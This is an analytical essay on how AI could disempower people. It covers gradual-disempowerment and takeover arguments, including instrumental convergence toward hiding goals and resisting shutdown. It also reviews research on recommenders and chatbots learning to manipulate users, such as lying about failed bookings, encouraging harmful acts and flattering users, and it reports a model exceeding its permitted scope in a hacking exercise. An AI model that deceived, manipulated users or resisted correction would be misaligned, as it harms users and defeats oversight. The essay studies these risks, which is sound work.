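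The Netherlands partly reversed its shift to cars without ruining itself. In the 1950s and 1960s, Dutch planners widened roads and cleared space for cars, and cycling declined steeply. In 1971, traffic killed more than 3,000 people in the country, over 400 of them children. Parents calling themselves Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder") blocked streets in protest, and the 1973 oil embargo gave the government another reason to listen. Over the following decades, national and local authorities built a network of separate cycle paths and slowed or removed cars in residential streets. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. Car ownership kept rising, and they still travel most of their kilometres by car, but they did reconsider what streets are for long after the question had seemed settled.

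Chernobyl is a case against the view that people can change the technologies they choose. One of the plant's four reactors exploded in April 1986, in the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. The other three were running again by the end of 1987. After a serious fire in 1991, Ukraine's parliament voted to close the whole plant by the end of 1993. As the date approached, the newly independent country was desperately short of energy, and parliament reversed its decision. In 1995, Western governments promised money to help close the plant. The last reactor shut down in December 2000, more than fourteen years after the explosion.

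Ukrainians kept Chernobyl running because they needed the electricity that winter. They knew exactly what the plant could do, so this was not technological somnambulism, and no company had talked them into wanting it. Ukraine was also much poorer than the Netherlands, which may explain a good part of the difference. But the Dutch could also go back to their old way of getting about, because millions of them still owned bicycles and knew how to ride them. An office that hands its work to AI and lets its experienced staff go can reverse the decision only as long as it can find people who remember how to do the work.

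## The case that AI removes the people on whom these patterns depended

In nearly all of Winner's examples, a large system needed people to run it and pay for it, which gave those people some influence over it. Utilities needed customers, weapons makers needed a majority in Congress, and railroads needed crews who turned up for work. Several AI researchers now argue that institutions have served people reasonably well because of this need, and that AI will end it.

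The argument has two versions that are easy to confuse. In one, AI systems do what companies and governments ask, and people lose influence because nobody needs their work or cooperation anymore. In the other, AI systems have their own aims and take control from people who are trying to keep it.

### Better and better scores

*What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes both versions, one in each half. It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out thousands of messages, count the votes each one brings in and keep the best. It can't use that method to help Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country, because the answer may not be known for decades, and people will still disagree about it then. Similarly, lowering the number of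 reported crimes is easier than preventing crime.

People have always found measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano claims that machine learning widens this gap, because a training procedure can try far more strategies than any campaign staff. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose author doubts that the scenario is likely, summarizes the result as AI pushing measurable goals well past the point where they track what people want. A police force that wants fewer complaints, for example, gets them at first by policing better, and later by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining.

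For a while people notice such things and choose better proxies. But as the economy grows more complicated, they need AI to make these corrections too, and they have to give that AI a measurable goal as well. Christiano thought that many optimizing systems would eventually work against any large correction, because it would lower their scores.

This is reverse adaptation without the sales department, but it doesn't depend on technological somnambulism. Christiano wanted to show how people could fail while paying attention. In the discussion that followed, he listed people being "asleep at the wheel", war and very fast progress among the things that would make matters worse. He also thought it more likely than not that people would avoid catastrophe.

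### The walk to the restaurant

Christiano's story depends on badly chosen targets. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, emphasized competition more. He asked readers to picture a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and he catches up. The person in front may change several times, but the whole group still gets there. Critch called this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it continues when somebody interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out which step.

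In his main story, the Production Web, companies buy software that manages their staff, and those that use it sparingly fall behind. The most automated companies trade mostly with one another, until together they can meet all their own needs. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people realize the damage to farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

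Critch then retold the story with software replacing the engineers before the managers. In a third version, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance. All three versions end the same way. Critch compared the pressure to compete to a control loop, like a thermostat that keeps a room at the same temperature wherever the cold comes in. If he is right, fixing or closing one company will achieve little unless somebody also reduces the pressure on the rest.

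Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained that one should look at the structure of the market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, before what any one firm does. This advice is close to Winner's, which is to ask what governs as well as who governs, though Critch does not mention Winner. It is even closer to Dafoe's account of competition between societies, with companies in place of states.

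The retellings make the idea clear, but they are not evidence for it, since an author can always give his stories the same ending. Critch also accepted that some processes of this kind are good, and that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

He is more persuasive when he questions the common remedy of keeping a human in charge of the final step. In another of his stories, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if their detectors report an attack. One detector malfunctions, and the same war follows whether a machine retaliates automatically or officers act on the false report. Kaiser Wilhelm likewise gained little from having the final say in 1914.

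### Why institutions answered to people

Competition is much older than AI, and so far companies have gone on hiring people and selling them things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. People influence institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly just because institutions need them. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

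The economy depends on people as workers and therefore as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and Kulveit and colleagues estimate that labour's share has been around 60 percent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator did the sum, but somebody still had to know which sum to do. An AI system that can do both leaves people much less to do.

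Several pressures encourage employers to replace people with AI. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, while each new accountant takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to software. Young people may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do it and gives employers another reason to automate. Falling wages may be a late warning of this change. In a simplified model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

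People could live on dividends instead of wages, but owning capital may not preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations, which fits what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, where people are prosperous but decide less and less. In the worse outcome, *absolute* disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford what they need to live.

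The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs and customs compete to spread. Until now, they could spread only through people. An ideology could do terrible harm, but one that destroyed its followers would eventually have no one left to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work would remove that limit.

The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because people did most of the spreading and it did little harm.

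Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they depended on their subjects for taxes, military service and everyday compliance. Even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse. A government that collected its revenue from AI companies and used machines for surveillance and policing would have much less to fear from its citizens.

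### The lesson of the oil states

The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from *rentier states*, countries whose governments live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. An ordinary government lives on taxes, so it has to keep its citizens productive, and taxpayers tend to demand a say in how it spends their money. A government with enough oil can do without taxes and use the oil money to keep the loyalty of the army and the leading families. It may give citizens free schooling and cheap petrol, but they have little power to demand these benefits.

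The same reasoning applies if a state's revenue comes from data centres instead of oil wells. The government taxes a few very profitable AI companies and pays everybody an income. This replaces lost wages, but it makes people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people protect themselves from the economy by trusting the government more, just when it has less reason to earn that trust.

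Norway is an exception. It began pumping oil in 1971 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But by then it already had strong parties, courts and a professional civil service, and it kept taxing its citizens. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil causes autocracy or mostly helps autocrats already in power. For AI, Norway's experience suggests that institutions built while people were needed can outlast that need by at least half a century.

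The comparison seems to understate the danger in another respect, because an oil state still needs people to pump the oil and carry the guns, while a state with machines for both would not. In Iran, the Shah's government lived largely on oil, but in the autumn of 1978 the oil workers went on strike and exports almost stopped. He left the country in January 1979, and in February his generals declared themselves neutral, which brought down the government he had left behind.

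Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on voters to restrain companies, or on public opinion to restrain the government, because the same pressures act on the economy, politics and culture, and influence in one can be used to gain influence in another. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both the law and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise spend some of that profit on making the replacement legal and respectable. A country that resisted the replacement would also risk falling behind its rivals.

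Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe but not Winner. They share Winner's premise that people who each act sensibly can produce an outcome none of them chose, and they too describe institutions as drifting, but they drop his premise that people are present at every step.

If disempowerment went far enough, reverse adaptation would end, because large systems would no longer depend on what people wanted. The managers Winner described shaped people's wants because they needed customers. Companies that sold mainly to other automated companies wouldn't need to do this, and the patio-heater offers would stop once households had no money to spend. A senator wouldn't have to vote for a bomber to save jobs in Seattle if machines built the plane.

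### Human judgment as an expensive bottleneck

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government might lose the people on whom these patterns depended. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, larger dangers. Sahoo imagines AI systems that choose which information reaches officials and favour whatever holds attention. Officials move money and staff to the latest emergency, and an economist who forecasts systemic risks is interrupted so often that she leaves.

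Human deliberation was already slow, and without the experts it is no longer very good. Institutions come to treat it as an "expensive bottleneck" and hand more decisions to AI, which gives people even less practice at deliberating. The AI systems keep pursuing the values their makers gave them at the start. Elections still take place, but the winners approve recommendations they can't assess.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting a decision, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures come from equations and starting values that Sahoo chose, not from data about any government, so they shouldn't count as a forecast.

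Some parts of the mechanism are also more plausible than others. Governments neglected slow dangers long before AI. Values from 2026 are unlikely to still bind AI systems in 2050, since developers now replace their models every few months. But the loss of expertise is a real risk.

Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency. Governments would protect the budgets of institutions that look far ahead and reserve some important decisions for people, even where AI might decide better, because people who never deliberate lose the ability to do it. This would be expensive, and a government under pressure from rivals would be tempted to drop it. But an agency that regularly made decisions without AI would at least find out what it had come to depend on, as Winner wanted.

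### Wouldn't a faithful AI warn them?

In Critch's story, every company has a program that manages better than any human executive. It is hard to see why the program wouldn't tell the board what was happening, and Christiano raised this objection with Critch. He argued that a program that really served the shareholders would explain the situation to them, and when food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure those as it did to secure electricity. If it didn't, it would be failing the people it worked for, and the problem would be the AI system rather than competition.

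The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point about society as a whole in the discussion of Christiano's essay. He thought that people with fairly faithful AI would soon use it to build more faithful AI and to undo damage such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. He therefore expected that people would either recover control or lose nearly all of it, and that any outcome in between would not last.

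Critch replied that the board might already know. In his scenario, the program at first meets the directors regularly so that they can correct it. The directors ask for fewer meetings because they slow the company down. The program warns that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board would like all the others to slow down, but none will slow down alone. They are like a fisherman whose honest adviser tells him that the cod are running out, but also that other boats will catch his share if he stays in port.

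This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch considers the program in his story slightly less aligned than before, meaning that it fits its owners' wishes a little less closely. Christiano thought that a program that keeps the directors happy from day to day while moving ever further from what they want is a clear case of misalignment.

The rest of the case depends on how much a company loses by looking after people, and Christiano thought it would lose very little. Suppose one owner reinvests 95 percent of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousand-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss closer to a third. Either way, the owner would be several thousand times richer than before.

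Shulman added that the world has fewer great powers than fishing boats, and that a handful of governments could force companies to slow down. If their own AI advisers warned that everyone was about to die, these governments would have the same reason to cooperate that has kept them from nuclear war. Critch was not reassured. In 2021 he estimated a chance of 10 percent or more that, this century, rival cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out.

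Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument when the story ends in extinction. Directors and presidents also need oxygen, and an AI adviser that served them even moderately well would warn them of the danger. For everyone to die by accident, either the AI must fail its own users or the leaders of the most powerful governments must fail to reach an agreement on which their own lives depend. The second is possible, but it is a much less ordinary failure than Critch's story suggests.

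The objection is much weaker for people whose AI has no power behind it. In a state funded by AI as an oil state is funded by oil, the ruler's AI adviser may be perfectly faithful to him and correctly tell him that he no longer needs the taxpayers. A citizen's own AI could warn her of this and write an eloquent petition, but it couldn't restore her power to strike. Kulveit and colleagues accept that faithful AI could help, since they recommend AI delegates that would argue for ordinary people at machine speed. But these delegates would have to secure people's rights while people still had bargaining power.

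*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues that the loss isn't inevitable. Handing work to AI does not by itself disempower anyone permanently, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. Norway kept all of these with its oil. The first version of the argument therefore gives good reason to worry about people losing leverage over one another, but it doesn't show that everyone will lose control to machines that follow instructions.

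### Machines with aims of their own

Even people who make the argument sometimes shift from one version to the other. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said that they could not go back, partly because they would have no other way of getting the work done. That is the kind of dependence that kept Chernobyl open. But he added that almost all the "people" doing anything in the world by then would not want the humans to go back. This second reason applies only if the AIs have preferences of their own and don't merely do as their users ask.

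The usual reason for expecting machines to resist is an argument from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps:

1. An AI system that plans ahead is pursuing some goal.
2. For most goals, it helps to stay in operation, to have more money and computing power, and to prevent anyone from changing the goal.
3. Training rewards behaviour, and developers can't reliably check which goal lies behind it, so the goal may not be the one they intended.
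4. If people discover the difference, they will try to correct the system or switch it off. The system therefore has a reason to hide the difference and, if it becomes capable enough, to resist.

No step in the argument requires hatred or consciousness. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the argument is conditional. Whether more resources or freedom of action would help depends on the system and the limits on what it can do, so a capable AI need not seek power. A system that plans only to the end of a short task gains little from continuing to exist afterward.

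The second half of Christiano's essay reaches a similar conclusion by looking at selection. Training searches through many possible systems and keeps those that score well. One system may do the task because that is its aim, while another may do it because good scores bring it wider use and more influence. The two can look the same during training, so developers may select the second without knowing it.

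Drift describes outcomes that nobody chooses, but in Christiano's scenario the AI systems choose the outcome, and people fight them and lose. A writer at Vox thought Christiano was worried about machines that were good at persuading people, and Shulman complained that the mild phrasing of Christiano's essay had encouraged the mistake. Shulman pointed out that AI systems that sought influence would end up controlling military force and would use it against people who objected. Christiano agreed that readers had misunderstood how his story ended.

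"Sleepwalking" can explain how people let AI systems take over, but not what the systems do afterwards. This version of the argument is consistent with Winner's view that people misunderstand their own creations when they think of them as tools, but not with his view that the apparent life in a machine is really human activity. The goals would belong to the machine, as in the science fiction he disliked.

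Nobody has shown, or can confidently rule out, that an AI system in general use has lasting aims of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe and widespread misalignment in its Claude models was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but listed reasons for doubt, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In October 2026, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, also from Anthropic, described a hacking exercise in which a Claude model exceeded its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.

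Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to the company's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

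Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Even so, the reviewers' reason for reassurance weakens with each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The people who do that research are also among those best placed to notice if a model has acquired aims of its own.

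## Whether optimizing systems gain by changing what people want

An AI system can have an incentive to change people without having lasting aims of its own. The program that sold patio heaters had only a revenue target, but it earned more once customers wanted warm patios. Winner's managers had the same incentive to shape demand. This part of reverse adaptation would become literal only if ordinary training targets rewarded machines for changing what people want, and machines responded by doing so.

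### When changing people pays

An *influence incentive* is a system's gain, under its own objective, from changing the people or conditions it is supposed to respond to. Where people's wants are concerned, the gain exists only if three things are true:

- **The system's actions affect what people want.** A recommender that picks someone's videos every evening may do this. A program that sorts parcels does not.
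- **The objective depends on what people want.** Clicks and purchases do. If a panel of experts scores a news summarizer on accuracy alone, the program may well change its readers' interests, but it gains nothing by doing so.
- **The effects count in the objective.** If a company scores each recommendation only by the next click, a taste that the viewer acquires next month earns that recommendation nothing.

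*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents this reasoning as a diagram, with nodes for the system's decision, its score and each relevant fact about the world, and arrows from causes to effects. In the paper's example, a program chooses posts for a user and scores a point when she clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks. Another runs from the posts to her later opinions, and another from those opinions to the clicks.

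The test for an incentive is whether the user would click more or less often if her opinions were what a different choice of posts would have made them, but the posts on her screen stayed the same. If so, the program has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over her opinions. They proved that such an incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision, through the opinions, to the score. Her *original* opinions also affect her clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the posts because she held them before the program chose the posts.

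The diagram is better at ruling incentives out than at establishing them, because a missing path means there is no incentive, whatever the numbers, while a path means only that there may be one. The diagram also doesn't measure an incentive's strength, so one worth a thousandth of a click looks the same as one that doubles the site's traffic.

### A viewer who likes cookery

A made-up example shows how the strength can vary. Suppose a video site scores its recommender by the hours a viewer watches. She likes cookery, and if the recommender gives her cookery, she watches five hours a week. If it gives her celebrity feuds instead, she watches three hours in the first week, but then gets drawn in and watches eight hours a week.

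| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present wants | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Change her wants | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Change her wants, valued by her original tastes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Over three weeks, the recommender gains four hours by changing her tastes, although by her original tastes the feuds are worth a third as much as the cookery. If only the first week counts, changing her tastes loses the recommender two hours, so there is no reason to do it.

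Many training procedures fall between these extremes. They multiply each reward by a discount factor *g*, between 0 and 1, for each week of delay, so later rewards count for less. Serving her present wants then earns 5 + 5*g* + 5*g*², and changing them earns 3 + 8*g* + 8*g*². Changing them gives more reward when *g* + *g*² is more than 2/3, which happens when *g* is above about 0.46. So the system gains by changing her wants even if an hour next week counts for only half as much as an hour now.

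Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They considered a person with two possible sets of wants and no way back from the new set to the old. If the system can earn a higher average score after the change than it ever could before, then over a long enough period every best-scoring strategy includes making the change. This holds however large the initial loss in score, because the loss happens only once. In their example, a program can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first conspiracy video and loves all the later ones, so a program whose score covers three or more steps does best by converting him.

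The theorem assumes that a change in taste can't be reversed, but real tastes often fade. If the cookery lover had tired of feuds after two weeks and left the site, the recommender would have gained 11 hours instead of 15, and one that planned further ahead would not have changed her tastes. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it. They note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence users and creates others.

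### Short-sighted systems and the tests that choose between them

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how even a system trained only on the next click can change people's tastes in cases like the cookery lover's. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the people or data it later works with.

The researchers set up a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. A selfish move adds half a point now, and a cooperative move adds a full point in the next round. Training counted only the current round, so the program should have learned to be selfish, and when it trained alone it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and at intervals replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the programs often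 ended up cooperating, even though training still counted only the current round. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the procedure copied them.

Krueger and colleagues tried the same thing with a small simulated news recommender. Seeing a story increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the top story used the service less. Selection among 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than about 60 percent of clicks correctly, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the drift. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so they showed that selection can speed it up, but not that it happens to real readers.

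The mix of readers also changed in the toy recommender. A site can end up with an audience that wants what it supplies without changing anyone's mind, because the people who wanted something else left. The electricity customers Winner wrote about mostly could not leave, so he had less reason to consider this possibility.

Companies select among programs whenever they run an A/B test, in which they give two versions to different groups of users and keep the one that does better. Suppose the video site tests two recommenders, both trained only on the next hour of viewing, and one happens to favour feuds. The cookery version wins by five hours to three if the site compares the first week, but the feuds version wins by eight to five if it compares the third. Neither program plans ahead, but the later comparison selects the one that changed its viewers. When the site later retrains the winner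 on recent data, that data will show that this viewer likes feuds, so even a recommender that serves only present wants will keep recommending feuds.

### Simulated users with movable tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much a recommender would change its users' preferences if it could. They simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Their tastes could shift, and users whose tastes were near either of two points on the circle chose less randomly, which made them easier to keep engaged.

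One recommender maximized immediate engagement and another maximized engagement over the whole series of interactions. A third also planned ahead, but earned extra credit for choices that suited the users' original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The results, added up over each series, were:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices, judged by original tastes |
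|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with penalty for influence | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender drove nearly everyone's tastes to the same small region of the circle. It got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes.

This comes close to a literal mechanism. Shifting what users wanted increased engagement, though nobody had programmed the system to do it. The penalty largely stopped the shift, but a strong enough penalty might suppress any behaviour, whatever its cause. The short-sighted recommender is a cleaner comparison because it lacks only the future payoff. It shifted users in the same direction but much less, which suggests that most of the shift, though not all of it, depended on that payoff.

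Carroll and colleagues simulated the users in their experiment. They chose a set-up in which a recommender that optimizes for the long term would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and they said that real settings may not have this property. Their simulation shows what an optimizing system does when people's preferences are easy to change and changing them serves its objective, but not how often either condition holds in practice.

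### Pleasing, deceiving and changing

Chatbots can in principle do more than recommenders, because they can argue. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They tried four kinds of conversation:

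- Users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.
- Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and it learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and the chatbot learned to play down the risks. The simulated users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

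Only the smoking conversations clearly involve changing what somebody wants. A chatbot that agrees with an extremist appeals to views he already holds, and a traveller who hears a lie about her flight still wants to fly. The researchers called their smoking set-up unrealistic.

A better example came from an attempt to fix the booking chatbot. When the researchers removed from the training data conversations that another model had judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Nobody had asked it to do this. It could not provide the flights, so it tried to make users want them less, which is reverse adaptation on a small scale.

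Williams and colleagues also found that the harm could be very selective. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and gave them bad advice, while giving everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed nothing unusual, so a company that relied on average scores could easily miss the harm.

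Competition for an audience has similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the messages they preferred. Both models generally became more persuasive and less honest, even though they had instructions to stick to the facts. In one example, a post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 instead of 78.

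The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, comes from one model, whose share of posts with disinformation went from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The same training reduced the other model's share from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. The abstract also reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these came from different training methods. The 14 percent rise was an increase in deceptive pitches from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of the total. El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

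The experiment is good evidence that a model will adopt a salesman's bad habits without being told to. It provides little evidence about whether models change what people want, because each simulated person made one choice and the experiment did not track what they wanted afterwards. It therefore could not reward a model for changing the audience's preferences.

### ChatGPT's flattering week

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it used in training. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main signal limiting flattery.

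Some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But its automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test liked it, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

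No public case comes closer to selection for influence in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Training probably rewarded the flattery and the A/B test then favoured it, even though OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it. But OpenAI introduced several changes at once and withdrew them all at once, so its account doesn't establish that removing the ratings alone would have stopped the flattery. It also withdrew the update after a few days, which was hardly long enough to find out whether the update had changed what anyone wanted.

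### Evidence from real users

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They could not observe users' values directly, so they had an automated system rate each conversation for its *potential* to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher when people talked about their relationships.

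The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and one said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, the category closest to a change in what someone wants. But they could detect one only if the user recognized the harm in the same conversation, and a person whose values had changed might not see the change as harmful.

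The ratings are more worrying, because in a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those that carried a moderate or severe risk. A company that trained directly on these ratings would be rewarding risky interactions. In practice, developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores instead. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts that they had designed to bring out bad answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change the rate of disempowering answers. So training does not have to reinforce the risky answers that users approve of, though this preference model did little to protect users from them.

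Field evidence suggests a different mechanism, in which a recommender may get better at serving existing wants without creating new ones. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and rearranged their feeds, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended. As with the retraining of the cookery lover's recommender, a temporary change in behaviour became permanent. But here people had started the change, and the paper suggests that such campaigns can uncover tastes that users already had.

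In at least one important case, researchers have struggled to find larger effects on attitudes. Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These people spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Three months is short, and many of them had used ranked feeds for years, so the result doesn't rule out slower effects.

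Another reason to expect small effects is that finding people who already like celebrity feuds is usually easier than converting someone who likes cookery. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which should have left more room for gradual persuasion, and found no significant increase in harm. They blamed unstable training and expected better methods to cause more harm. Developers have since become much better at training models on long tasks, so instability may be less of an obstacle now.

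Studies of real people have not yet produced the kind of evidence that the simulations did. To show that a system literally gains by changing what people want, a company would have to train two versions of it, one of which was not rewarded for changes in its users, and track what both groups of users came to want over months or years. The experiment would be expensive, and the companies that could run it have little reason to publish a positive result, which would be uncomfortable for them.

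### Taking the payoff away

If a system influences what users want because it is rewarded for doing so, designers can try to remove that reward. Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring a recommender by the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender would still gain by finding posts she likes, but not by changing her preferences. This works only if the predictions reflect her original preferences, so the incentive returns if the model has learned from people whom earlier posts had already changed.

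Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any benefit from its changes would go to another program. This worked well in their simple games but poorly in the toy news recommender. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful but scored better on safety tests, which is arguably worse than no fix.

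The penalty in the 2022 recommender experiment worked best, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues called this loss slight, but a video site would not, particularly if its rivals kept the long-term version without the penalty. Critch's argument about competition applies fully here. Compared with the short-sighted recommender, the penalized one had only about 8 percent less engagement and served users' original tastes far better.

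### Earlier wants or later ones

Each of these penalties needs a baseline, and somebody has to decide whose preferences it uses. Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she asks it to order a burger. If the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her, she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. That outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

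They compared eight standards for judging such cases and found a flaw in each. Judging each moment by what the person wants at that moment gives a system an incentive to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. Judging everything by the person's *final* wants permits even more, because it ignores any earlier objection. Ordinary training on human ratings resembles this standard, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

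Using the person's *original* wants can still cause harm. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he first uses the system, the system will keep him believing in them. Using original wants also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but hates it once he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition will change his wants and make him miserable.

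Carroll and colleagues also considered judging a system by the wants a person would have developed without it. This allows for natural growth but rules out helping anyone grow further. Their most cautious standard permits a plan only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI. In many of their examples, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. The standard could bar a tutor from teaching mathematics to a boy who hates it now but would be very glad of it at twenty.

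We can't settle the matter from the numbers. Suppose the viewer used to watch soap operas for five hours a week, sat through three hours of Verdi and then wanted much more of it. The table would be the same, including the last row, but most people would say the site had educated her. Hayek made much the same point against Galbraith.

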